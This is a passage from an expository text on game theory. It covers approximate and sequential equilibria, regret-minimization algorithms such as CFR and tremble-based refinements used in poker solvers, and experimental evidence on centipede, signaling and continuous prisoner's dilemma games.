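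Any positive $a_1$ reveals Bob's choice, so Ann wants to pay as little as possible but more than nothing. If she paid nothing, she would have to guess, and Bob could make her wrong half the time by randomising, so she would prefer to pay a little. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

If Bob picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and Ann pays ε and guesses correctly, their strategies form an ε-equilibrium for any positive ε up to 1. As ε goes to zero, the outcomes converge to one in which Ann pays nothing and still always guesses correctly. Players can approach the payoffs of this outcome, but no strategies can produce it, because Ann learns nothing if she pays nothing.

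### Continuous information

Greinecker and colleagues trace such problems to sudden changes in information. In the game above, an arbitrarily small change in $a_1$ turns a useless signal into a perfect one. They therefore study games in which each signal has a probability density, relative to a fixed distribution, that varies continuously with earlier actions. If Ann saw $a_1b$ with a bell-shaped error, she would learn almost nothing from a tiny payment, and an equilibrium would exist.

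For these games, Greinecker and colleagues define sequential equilibrium as a limit of profiles that are nearly optimal at every event that matters strategically. Because nearby actions have similar consequences, it is enough to test events that do not fix a player's own earlier actions exactly. Suitable strategies can reach all such events with positive probability. They prove that a sequential equilibrium always exists in this class, and that actual strategies produce it. The limit does not specify what a player does after actions that the player's own plan rules out, although the strategies leading to it do.

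The assumption excludes games in which a player chooses from a continuum and others observe the exact choice. Each choice would need its own signal with positive probability under the fixed distribution, but only countably many signals can have positive probability. The theory therefore does not cover bargaining in which offers can be any size and are openly observed, or price leadership in which rivals see the leader's exact price. It still allows players to observe choices from a finite set, and to choose from a continuum if nobody moves afterwards.

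Greinecker and colleagues apply their definition to two firms that choose outputs one after the other. When the firms in the two-firm market used earlier choose simultaneously, each produces 1/3 and earns about 0.111. If one firm instead moves first and the other sees its output exactly, the leader produces 1/2 and earns 0.125, because the follower cuts its output to 1/4.

Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that if the follower sees the leader's output with a small, bounded error, the leader's advantage vanishes in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If the follower expects an output of exactly 1/3, it treats any variation in what it sees as noise, so the leader has no reason to produce more.

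But a signal close to 1/2 cannot come from an output of 1/3 if the error is small enough, so in a sequential equilibrium the follower must respond to such a signal by producing about 1/4. The leader can therefore secure a profit of nearly 0.125 by producing 1/2, and its expected profit in every sequential equilibrium must be at least about that much when the error is small. Together with Maggi's result, this means that no sequential equilibrium is in pure strategies once the error is small enough.

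## What does low regret guarantee at decisions that are rarely reached?

Every finite game has an exact equilibrium, but games like poker are so large that programs usually compute only an approximate one. A common method is to have two copies of a program play each other many times while each adjusts its strategy to keep its regret low. A player's regret is how much higher its payoff would have been if it had played the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, every time.

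### From regret to approximate equilibrium

Suppose that two players play the same game $T$ times, using the profile $\sigma^t$ in round $t$. Player $i$'s average regret is

$$R_i^T=\frac1T\,\max_{\sigma_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^t)-u_i(\sigma^t)\big].$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret for both players gives an approximate equilibrium. Let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the players' average strategies over all the rounds. A fixed strategy earns the same against $\bar\sigma_2$ as it would have earned on average against player 2's actual play. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel out:

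$$\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\bar\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2')=R_1^T+R_2^T .$$

The left side is also the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from $(\bar\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2)$, because their payoffs from that profile add up to zero. Neither gain can be negative, so if each regret is at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε. The average strategies therefore form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The argument fails if payoffs don't sum to zero.

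Low regret limits a player's expected loss before play begins, which weights the loss at each decision by the probability that play reaches it. If both regrets are 0.005, the tolerance is 0.01, and a player may lose 0.1 at a decision that arises one time in ten, or 10 at a decision that arises one time in a thousand. If the opponent never lets a decision arise, low regret does not limit the loss there.

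### Counterfactual regret

The number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game, so a program can't track the regret for each one. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved this problem in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Their method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), tracks a separate regret at each information set $I$:

$$R_i^T(I)=\frac1T\,\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{-i}^t(I)\,\big[u_i(\sigma^t_{I\to a}\mid I)-u_i(\sigma^t\mid I)\big].$$

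Here $\sigma^t_{I\to a}$ is the profile $\sigma^t$ except that player $i$ always chooses $a$ at $I$. The weight $\pi_{-i}^t(I)$ is the probability that the opponent's moves and chance would lead to $I$ if player $i$ always chose the actions that lead there. The weight is therefore lower if the opponent tends to avoid $I$, but not if player $i$ does.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets, so the player can reduce regret at each information set separately. To do this, the player can choose each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret, or at random if no action has any. If payoffs vary by at most $\Delta$ and the player has $n$ information sets with at most $m$ actions each, total regret is at most $\Delta n\sqrt{m}/\sqrt{T}$. They used this method to solve a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em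 with about $1.65\times10^{12}$ game states. The computation ran for two billion rounds and took less than 14 days on four processors.

A small zero-sum game illustrates the effect of the weights. Player 2 can continue or stop, in which case nobody pays anything. If player 2 continues, player 1 can take 5 from player 2 or move on. After moving on, player 1 can take 8 or nothing. Player 2 should stop, but if player 2 continues by mistake, player 1 should move on and take 8.

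Under CFR, both players choose at random in the first round. Moving on is then worth only 4 to player 1, who would take the 8 half the time, so taking 5 looks better. Player 2 stops in every later round because continuing loses money. Both of player 1's decisions then have zero weight, so player 1 never revises the plan to take 5.

After 1,000 rounds, player 1's average regret is 0.00175 and player 2's is 0.00225. Neither can gain more than 0.004 by deviating from the average strategies. But if player 2 continues by mistake, player 1 almost always takes 5 instead of 8. Playing more rounds brings the regrets closer to zero but doesn't correct this. Player 1's choice could be even worse in an exact Nash equilibrium, since player 1 could plan to take nothing and player 2 would still have no reason to continue.

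### Forcing both players to make mistakes

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, force the players to choose every action with at least a small probability ξ, as in Selten's perturbed games. The algorithm learns how to divide the remaining probability. Their regret bound is the same as for ordinary CFR, but it applies to the perturbed game. The average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium of the perturbed game, not a perfect equilibrium of the original game.

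In the game above, player 2 must now continue with probability at least ξ, so player 1 keeps learning. The table shows how many rounds after the first it takes before player 1 begins to shift towards moving on. It also shows how much player 1 still loses after a mistake by player 2, once learning is complete, because of player 1's own forced mistakes:

| Tremble ξ | Rounds before player 1 begins to shift | Remaining loss after player 2 continues |
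|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.011 |

A larger tremble speeds up learning but leaves a larger error. Farina and colleagues found the same trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use as a benchmark. They measured the largest regret at any information set, given that play had reached it. In the larger of their two versions of the game, this regret was about a hundred times smaller with well-chosen trembles than with standard algorithms. Trembles between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. At 0.001, the program learned very slowly at rarely reached decisions, and at 0.05 or more, the forced mistakes left too large an error.

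The problem gets worse in deeper games. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the counterfactual regret at an information set by the probability that the opponent and chance allow play to reach it, which gives the regret of a player who is already there. If play reaches a decision only after three opponent mistakes, each with probability 0.01, that probability is one in a million. The player's regret there falls to 0.01 only when the counterfactual regret falls to $10^{-8}$. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound for a single information set would require $2\times10^{16}$ rounds. CFR usually does better than this bound, but its counterfactual regret still has to be divided by the same tiny probability.

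### Rare in one game, common in another

Poor play at unreached decisions can matter even against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Strong poker programs first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then improve it during play by solving the part of the game they have reached. The opponent may have reached that part with a different strategy from the one the blueprint assumed. To guard against this, the program can solve a modified "gadget" game, in which the opponent chooses between entering this part of the game and taking the payoff available against the blueprint.

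*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the danger with a version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 for matching, 0 for not matching and −1 for forfeiting. Suppose player 1's blueprint is to forfeit half the time and otherwise choose heads. Player 1 then averages 0 if player 2 chose heads and −0.5 if player 2 chose tails.

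In the gadget game, player 2 can accept those results instead of playing on. Any strategy that gives player 2 no reason to play on is an equilibrium for player 1, including the blueprint. In the full game, player 1 always has to choose, so the blueprint forfeits half the time. Forfeiting seems harmless in the gadget game because player 2 never plays on there.

The remedy is to make player 2 play on with a small probability and let that probability shrink to zero. Forfeiting is then strictly worse for player 1 than either heads or tails, so player 1 never forfeits. This raises player 1's worst possible average result from −0.5 to at least 0, compared with 0.5 in the equilibrium of the full game. Kubíček and colleagues need such trembles only at the added decisions, where the opponent chooses whether to enter. In tests on Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and liar's dice, a best-responding opponent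 never gained more against the refined solutions than against ordinary ones, and in some cases gained less than half as much.

### Reaching a perfect equilibrium exactly

A fixed tremble always leaves some error. Removing it requires finding the limit as the tremble vanishes. In two-player zero-sum games this takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the size of the game tree. *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (Farina and Gatti, 2016) shows this for Selten's perfect equilibrium, using linear programming. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) extends the result to a stricter concept that applies Myerson's ranking of mistakes to the actions at each information set.

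Solving the game at one very small tremble ε isn't enough, because the solution might change at a smaller one. Ganzfried's algorithm finds a formula for the solution that holds for every sufficiently small ε and then takes the limit. Here too, the order of the steps matters. In Blume and Meier's one-player game, the player can take 1 at once or move on and choose between 1 and 0. In Ganzfried's perturbed solution, she moves on with probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and she both moves on and chooses 1 with probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)^2$. Both probabilities go to zero, so their limits don't determine her second choice. The ratio has to be taken before the limit. It equals $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, the probability that she chooses 1 if she has moved on, and it goes to one, so she plans to choose 1.

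Farina and Gatti prove that finding a perfect equilibrium in two-player games that aren't zero-sum is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. No polynomial-time method is known for either problem. Myerson's proper equilibrium, with mistakes in complete plans, is also no harder to find than a Nash equilibrium in games given as trees. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, settling a question that had been open for almost two decades. The result is surprising because the usual construction ranks all of a player's plans, and there can be exponentially many.

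Linear programming is too slow for very large games, so researchers have also looked for learning methods that reach a perfect equilibrium. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria*, combine a tremble ε with entropy, which rewards players for spreading their choices. If each player moves once and has $n$ actions, the resulting equilibrium satisfies, up to a constant factor in λ,

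$$p(a)=\varepsilon+(1-n\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a')}} .$$

Without the tremble, this is the logit quantal response rule. Entropy makes the equilibrium unique at each stage, which helps the algorithm follow it as ε goes to zero and λ goes to infinity. The limit is a perfect equilibrium if $1/\lambda$ stays below a high enough power of ε. Otherwise it may not be, as we can see from a game in which player 2 pays player 1 these amounts:

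| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 should choose L, and in a perfect equilibrium player 1 chooses A in case player 2 chooses R by mistake. With ε = 0.01, player 2 makes this mistake about 1 per cent of the time, so A is worth about 0.01 more than B. If λ = 1/ε² = 10,000, player 1 notices this difference and chooses A 99 per cent of the time. If λ is only 1/√ε = 10, player 1 chooses A about 52 per cent of the time, and this falls to one half as ε vanishes. As in Cao and Dang's method, the result depends on which imperfection vanishes first. Here, however, optimisation errors have to vanish before mistakes do, because the target is a perfect equilibrium and not just a sequential one.

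In small poker games, the average regret across information sets was orders of magnitude lower with Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm than with CFR. Their algorithm didn't always come closer to a Nash equilibrium, judged from the start of the game; CFR came closer in the card game Goofspiel. Bernasconi and colleagues prove how fast their algorithm's exploitability falls, but how fast its strategies approach a perfect equilibrium is an open question.

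Ren and colleagues' version of CFR starts with a large tremble, usually 0.1, and reduces it each time the largest regret at any information set falls below a threshold, which is then lowered too. This lets the program learn quickly at first without being stuck with large forced mistakes. With the tremble fixed at 0.001, the largest regret did not fall in a small version of Goofspiel. The proof that the method converges requires unlimited learning time at each stage, so in practice users have to tune the schedule.

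### Perturbing payoffs instead of actions

In learning algorithms, "perturbation" can also mean a change to payoffs that leaves players free to avoid an action. The aim is usually to make the latest strategy converge, not just the average. Unperturbed strategies can cycle forever, and averaging them takes a lot of computing resources if each is a large neural network.

Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, study this when a program sees only one sampled course of play per round. They add a payoff that pulls the player's strategy $\pi$ towards a reference strategy $\sigma$. One version adds $\mu\ln(\sigma(a)/\pi(a))$ to the payoff of action $a$. If $\sigma$ is uniform and never changes, a player's last choice settles at the logit rule with precision $1/\mu$. The other version adds

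$$\mu\,\frac{\sigma(a)-\pi(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

which becomes very large if the player almost stops using an action. Averaged over the player's own choices, this term is exactly zero, so later perturbations cancel out and add no sampling noise to the estimates.

Both versions made the latest strategy much less exploitable than unperturbed learning did in four benchmark games, but perturbation often made the average strategy worse. The first version usually did at least as well as the second, though the second did better in Leduc hold'em. Masaka and colleagues regularly replace the reference strategy with the current one so that it doesn't permanently pull the learner towards uniform play.

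Low exploitability is also a guarantee only about expected payoffs before play begins. In the game where player 1 can take 5 or move on to 8, planning to take 5 isn't exploitable at all. With a fixed uniform reference strategy, player 2 would continue with positive probability, but that probability is only about $e^{-80}$, or $10^{-35}$, at μ = 0.1. A decision with so little weight has no practical effect on learning. If player 2 instead trembles with probability 0.01, the decision has a weight of 0.01, however much player 2 loses by the mistake.

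### Testing more deviations

Another way to strengthen regret is to compare a player's past choices with more alternatives. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) considers deviations that change the action at each decision point and can depend on what the player would otherwise have done. In the centipede game, one such deviation is to take at move 3 whenever the strategy would have passed there. The paper's algorithm, extensive-form regret minimization, extends CFR to these comparisons and also works in games that aren't zero-sum. If every player uses it, their joint play approaches a correlated form of equilibrium in which no deviation of the chosen kind is profitable. Including every such deviation is generally intractable, so the corrected version (2022) identifies four smaller families for which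 the algorithm is efficient.

This tests each decision more thoroughly, but it still relies on counterfactual regret, so the opponents' behaviour determines how much a decision counts. In the game with 5 and 8, player 1 would have gained 1.75 in the first round from "move on and take 8", and nothing afterwards. The average gain goes to zero, so taking 5 passes this test too. Because the method has no tremble, its guarantee can't cover decisions that opponents never allow.

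### Regret as a reason to choose

So far, regret has measured past play, and a program reduces it by learning what the opponent does. Some theories instead use regret to explain a single choice by a player who doesn't know what the opponent will do. For each plan, the player considers everything the opponent might do, works out how much better the best plan would have been in each case, and takes the largest difference. The player then picks the plan for which this number is smallest.

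Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, have all players delete every strategy that doesn't minimise this largest regret, then repeat the calculation with the strategies that remain. With the laboratory stakes from the centipede game, the largest regrets are as follows:

| Plan | First mover (dollars) | Second mover (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Take at the first opportunity | 6.00 | 2.40 |
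| Pass, then take | 4.80 | 0.40 |
| Pass both times | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The first mover passes both times and the second mover takes at move 4, so play reaches the last move, whereas in Nash equilibrium it ends at the first move. By passing both times, the first mover avoids missing out on the $6.40 they would get if the second mover never took.

The traveller's dilemma takes a second round of deletion. Two players each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. In the first round, claims from 96 to 100 have the smallest maximum regret, 3, so all other claims are deleted. Among the remaining claims, 97 has a maximum regret of 2 and each of the others has 3, so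 both players claim $97.

These predictions don't converge to a Nash equilibrium, because the theory has no error that could shrink to zero. At the predicted outcomes, the first mover in the centipede game could gain 80 cents by taking at move 3, and either traveller could gain a dollar by claiming 96. The players forgo these gains because they aren't responding to a correct prediction of what the other player will do. The theory does agree with Nash equilibrium if every player has a strategy that is strictly best whatever the others do, since only that strategy has no regret.

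Renou and Schlag (2010), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, restore equilibrium expectations. In the version with a parameter ε, players expect the others to follow the equilibrium with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and allow for any behaviour otherwise. They then minimise their largest regret over these possibilities. Here ε measures a player's doubt about the others, not a payoff loss or the player's own error rate. The equilibrium expectation plays no part when ε = 1, and the definition becomes Nash equilibrium when ε = 0. In a finite game, any limit of these equilibria as ε goes to 0 is also a Nash equilibrium.

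When both players in the investment game know that $\theta = 0.2$, investing pays 0.2 if the other player invests and −0.8 if not. If each expects the other to invest with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the expected payoff from investing is at least $0.2-\varepsilon$, so investing carries no regret as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, a player would hedge by investing only some of the time, and both investing is no longer an equilibrium. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, both investing and both staying out remain equilibria.

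The limit can still exclude some Nash equilibria. In the entry game, if the incumbent has any doubt that the entrant will stay out, it has positive regret if it plans to fight and none if it plans to accommodate. It therefore plans to accommodate however small the doubt is, as it does under Selten's trembles.

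## Do people's choices in experiments fit these models?

The centipede game is a useful test because in every Nash equilibrium the first mover takes the money at once. In a 1992 study, McKelvey and Palfrey had students from Caltech and Pasadena City College play it for cash. Of the 138 students, only one took at every opportunity and nine passed every time, according to Engineering & Science.

### How often people took the money

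Some sessions used the four-move game with the stakes given earlier. Others used a six-move version in which the pots keep doubling, so the first mover gets $25.60 if nobody takes. Students kept the same role throughout. They never met the same opponent twice, so they had no reason to build a reputation. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, report that the experimenters read the rules aloud, ran a practice session and corrected a quiz, so most players probably understood the game.

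The 1998 paper on AQRE fitted the model to these data, and *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) corrected some of the estimates. The table shows the percentage of players who took at each move they reached, along with the predictions of two fitted models. The second model adds a few players who always pass. The precision λ is for payoffs measured in dollars.

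| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four moves, observed** | 7 | 38 | 64 | 75 | | | |
| AQRE | 25 | 32 | 68 | 94 | | | 1.70 |
| AQRE with some who always pass | 9 | 31 | 78 | 94 | | | 3.31 |
| **Six moves, observed** | 1 | 6 | 21 | 53 | 73 | 85 | |
| AQRE | 24 | 25 | 24 | 48 | 84 | 98 | 0.61 |
| AQRE with some who always pass | 3 | 6 | 9 | 54 | 87 | 93 | 1.33 |

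Nash equilibrium predicts that the first mover will always take at once. First movers did so in 20 of the 281 four-move games and 2 of the 281 six-move games. EconPort, an online resource for experimental economics, reports a rate of 15 per cent in a version with higher stakes. Goeree and colleagues mention later experiments with prizes in the thousands of dollars, where people took more often but still usually passed at the first move. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play moved somewhat faster towards immediate taking.

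Most of this passing was not a mistake, given how the others played. In the four-move game, a first mover who took at once got 40 cents. One who passed and then took at move 3 could expect about $1.06, and one who always passed could expect $1.42. A second mover who took at move 2 got 80 cents, and one who passed and planned to take at move 4 could expect $1.39. Passing at move 4 is the only choice that loses money whatever the opponent does, and 14 of the 57 players who reached that move passed.

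The observed play is an approximate equilibrium only if the tolerance is large. On average, first movers earned $1.13 and second movers $1.01. Each group could have earned about 29 cents more with the best plan against the other group's observed choices. The pooled choices are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 29 cents, more than a quarter of what players earned.

### Altruists or errors?

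McKelvey and Palfrey's first explanation was that a few players are altruists and the rest know it. A player who puts more than 2/9 of the weight on the opponent's payoff, and the rest on their own, prefers to pass even at the last move. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that the 1992 model assumed 5 per cent of players always pass, and allowed for noise in actions and beliefs.

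Even without the noise, a 5 per cent chance of facing an altruist can change how selfish players behave. At move 3 of the four-move game, a selfish first mover gains from passing if that chance is more than 1/7. A selfish second mover can exploit this by sometimes passing at move 2, as an altruist would. In equilibrium, selfish second movers do so about 32 per cent of the time, so seeing a pass raises the first mover's belief that the other player is an altruist from 5 per cent to exactly 1/7. The first mover therefore always passes at move 1, and the model predicts taking rates of 0, 65, 86 and 86 per cent at the four moves. The observed rates also rise from move to move, but they start higher and rise less steeply.

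Mark Fey joined McKelvey and Palfrey to test this explanation in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*. In these games, the two pots start equal and their total stays the same. Each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. Taking at once is therefore both the selfish and the fair choice, and passing creates no extra money for an altruist to give away. More than half of the games still went past the first move, but they usually ended soon afterwards.

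Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2013), in *Social Centipedes*, provide further evidence against altruism as the explanation for passing. They divided people into groups and had them play a centipede game once. Players continued longer with outsiders than with members of their own group, whereas we would expect the opposite if they passed out of concern for the opponent.

Quantal response can explain passing without assuming that some players are altruists, because players can pass in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. In the AQRE at the fitted precision of 1.70, the expected payoff at move 1 is $1.06 from passing and $0.40 from taking. The model reproduces the rise in taking towards the end of the four-move game, and it fits far better than an alternative model in which people either play the Nash strategy or choose at random. That alternative fits best when nobody plays the Nash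 strategy.

The 1998 paper concludes that AQRE can account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism, but the corrected estimates support a weaker claim. With noise alone, the model predicts that about a quarter of first movers take immediately in either game, far more than did. Assuming that 3 or 4 per cent of players always pass makes the predictions for the early moves much more accurate. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is better when closer to zero, improves from −425 to −403 in the four-move game and from −534 to −454 in the six-move game. These players need not be altruists, since someone who is confused or expects the opponent to keep passing would behave the same way. Neither version of the model explains why a quarter of the second movers passed at move 4 of the shorter game.

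### What does a fitted precision measure?

If λ measured how carefully people choose, similar students should have a similar λ in similar games. But the AQRE estimate for the six-move game is only about a third of the estimate for the four-move game. Using the four-move estimate of 1.70 in the six-move game, we would predict that 67 per cent of players take at move 3 and 93 per cent at move 4, but the actual figures were 21 and 53 per cent.

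This is partly because the logit rule treats a doubling of all payoffs like a doubling of precision. The pots double with every pass, so the rule predicts that players become much more precise near the end, and they don't. Goeree and colleagues instead use a rule based on payoff ratios, which stay the same when all payoffs rise in proportion. With a single parameter for both games, it predicts that 16 per cent take at the first move of the shorter game and 5 per cent at the first move of the longer one. It does worse at later moves. At move 5 of the longer game, for example, it predicts 37 per cent, but 73 per cent took.

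Precision estimates have carried over better in other settings. Monica Capra and colleagues ran the pricing game described earlier in the laboratory. The average price was about 69 when the higher-priced firm sold 0.2 units and 121 when it sold 0.8, compared with logit predictions of 78 and 128. Those predictions used a precision estimate from an earlier experiment on a different game, so it could not be adjusted to fit these prices. This makes the result stronger evidence against the criticism that quantal response can fit anything than a close fit to the centipede data would be.

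Centipede players also seem to change with experience. Westveld and Hoff find that the four-move game ended 0.067 of a move earlier with each further game played, or about 0.6 of a move over a session of ten. To check whether this could be chance, they reshuffled the order of the games 1,000 times and never found a decline as steep. They also let precision change with the number of games played and differ between first and second movers, which improved the fit over earlier models. Near the fitted values, a higher λ shortens the predicted game, by about 0.4 of a move when λ rises from 1.70 to 3. But players in the data differed widely, so a common learning rate is a simplification.

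Differences between people affect the estimate of λ too. Suppose one action is worth $1 more than another, and half the players have a λ of 1 and half a λ of 5. The first group chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time and the second 99 per cent, for an overall rate of 86 per cent. Fitting a single λ to that overall rate gives 1.8, although the average λ is 3. *Homogeneity Bias* proves that this downward bias holds for a broad class of quantal response rules, so studies that ignore differences in skill make their subjects look less rational than they are.

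In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer model players who differ in how precisely they respond to payoffs. These players either know the true distribution of precision in the population or underestimate how precise others are. In experiments, they found significant evidence that choices are noisy but respond to payoffs, that players differ from one another, and that players underestimate others.

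### Players who think others are less sophisticated

The second version of Rogers and colleagues' model has a close relative that needs no noise except at the bottom. In level-k models, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose a best response to level 0, level-2 players to level 1, and so on. With the laboratory stakes of the four-move centipede game, this gives the following plans:

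| Level | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always passes | Takes at move 4 |
| 2 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |
| 3 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 2 |
| 4 | Takes at move 1 | Takes at move 2 |

A first mover takes at once only at level 4 or above. Players above level 0 optimise exactly but have wrong beliefs, whereas players in an AQRE have correct beliefs but make noisy choices. Both models predict a lot of passing, so it is hard to tell them apart from a single centipede game.

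Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 centipede games in which the models' predictions differ as much as possible. The total payoff grows in some games and stays constant, shrinks or goes up and down in others. Subjects stated a plan for each game and learned nothing about others' choices until the end, so the data reflect initial reasoning and not learning. The statistical analysis compares how well the models explain each person's choices instead of fitting one model to everyone.

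In most of the games, only about 10 per cent of subjects took at the first move. Level-k thinking or quantal response, depending on the subject, explained most of the other behaviour. Altruism and similar preferences explained very little. Subjects behaved more like equilibrium players when the total payoff was constant or shrinking, so the same person can look rational or not depending on how much there is to gain from passing.

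Hu and colleagues tested the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, a version of the level-based theory for sequential games. Players in this model believe that the others are a mixture of all the levels below their own, and they revise this belief as play goes on. An opponent who passes is more likely to be unsophisticated, which can make it worthwhile to pass again.

They first ran a pilot with 16 people, then used the results to choose six games, three of which should show a large effect of how subjects state their choices and three a small one. At Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, 192 people played every game under all three methods of choosing described earlier. Hu and colleagues then compared the theory with AQRE and with a hybrid in which players have levels but also make logit errors. The log-likelihoods were:

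| How subjects chose | Hybrid | AQRE | Hierarchy without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move by move | −920 | −975 | −1,009 |
| A choice for every move | −1,786 | −1,789 | −1,939 |
| First taking move only | −1,166 | −1,194 | −1,311 |
| All together | −3,927 | −3,986 | −4,270 |

The hybrid fits best overall, although its advantage over AQRE is not statistically significant when subjects state a choice for every move. Removing the errors worsens the fit much more than removing the levels. Allowing for errors also makes the subjects look more sophisticated, raising their estimated average level from 1.25 to about 4. As with the players who always pass, conclusions about people's reasoning depend on what else the model includes.

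The hierarchy without errors correctly predicted that games would end later when subjects named only their first taking move. The average game then ended at 4.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.86 for each of the other methods. But the effect was no larger in the three games where the theory had predicted a large one. When Hu and colleagues fitted the hybrid to the pilot data instead, it identified the games with the larger effects. They did this after the main results were known, so it is weaker support than a prediction made in advance. Because the move-by-move method reveals outcomes, subjects always played it last, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison.

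Evidence from other games is mixed on whether presentation matters. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 29 experiments that compared choosing during play with stating choices in advance. The survey found no difference in 16 experiments, a difference in 4 and mixed results in 9. Presentation did matter in the experiments by Schotter and colleagues mentioned earlier.

### Which equilibrium do people reach?

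Centipede data can't show which equilibrium is right as noise vanishes, because all the game's equilibria have the same outcome. Signaling games are more informative, since different theories select different outcomes in them. In the 1998 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey applied the logit selection to earlier signaling experiments by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt and by Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter. The selection predicted the patterns of behaviour, even in games where it conflicts with the intuitive criterion.

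The earlier example of job applicants shows this kind of conflict. The path from random choice leads to the equilibrium in which nobody applies, but the intuitive criterion rules that equilibrium out. New players in a laboratory are likely to be erratic at first, so they could plausibly follow a similar path.

McKelvey and Palfrey knew the experimental results before they made the comparison, but they could not tune the logit selection to fit them because it has no free parameter. The results are therefore evidence against the intuitive criterion as a description of how people reason. They are weaker evidence about the limit, because no subject plays with infinite precision.

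Behaviour at moderate precision can be a misleading guide to behaviour in the limit. In Zhang's game with a fine of 4, moderately noisy players mostly help, although helping disappears in the limit. In the centipede game, we already know the limit, but behaviour is far from it. Under the AQRE, nine in ten first movers would take at once only if λ were about 12, seven times the estimate of 1.70 from the four-move game. If the model is right, that estimate measures how noisy the students were, but it gives us no reason to expect that their λ would ever reach 12.

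### Cooperation when reactions are fast

Radner's theory predicts that cooperation can last in a long game because the gain from cheating at the end is small relative to the total payoff. An experimenter can get a similar effect by dividing a short game into more steps. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea did this in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), with prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. When players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most versions. With a single step, they hardly cooperated at all. Between these extremes, cooperation rose steadily as the steps became shorter, though with eight steps it was still less than half the rate in continuous play.

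A tolerance can explain this pattern. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player who defects only in the last step gains 1 in that step. If we spread the payoffs over a minute, the gain is 0.125 with eight steps and about 0.017 with sixty. A player who ignores gains below 0.02 would therefore cooperate to the end with sixty steps but not with eight. Here it makes no difference whether we measure the loss before play or at the last step, because the last second of a one-minute game is worth little even to a player who has reached it. In Radner's industry it does matter, because the final year is as valuable as any other and the firm still faces a large temptation when that year arrives.

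But constant defection is an equilibrium at every tolerance, so a theory based on tolerance alone permits cooperation without predicting it. Quick reactions also make it safer to start cooperating, because a player who meets a defector can stop within a second. This could explain the high cooperation rates even if players noticed every small gain.

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Maria Bigoni and colleagues compared games that ended at a known time with games that ended at random. Players cooperated as much or more when they knew the end time, although backward induction should then rule out cooperation. Those who knew it cooperated at first and defected near the end, as they would in Radner's model if they averaged only over the time remaining. With experience, they learned to defect later, whereas backward induction would suggest defecting earlier. Experience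 moved centipede players towards the exact equilibrium, since they learned to stop sooner, but it does not always have that effect.
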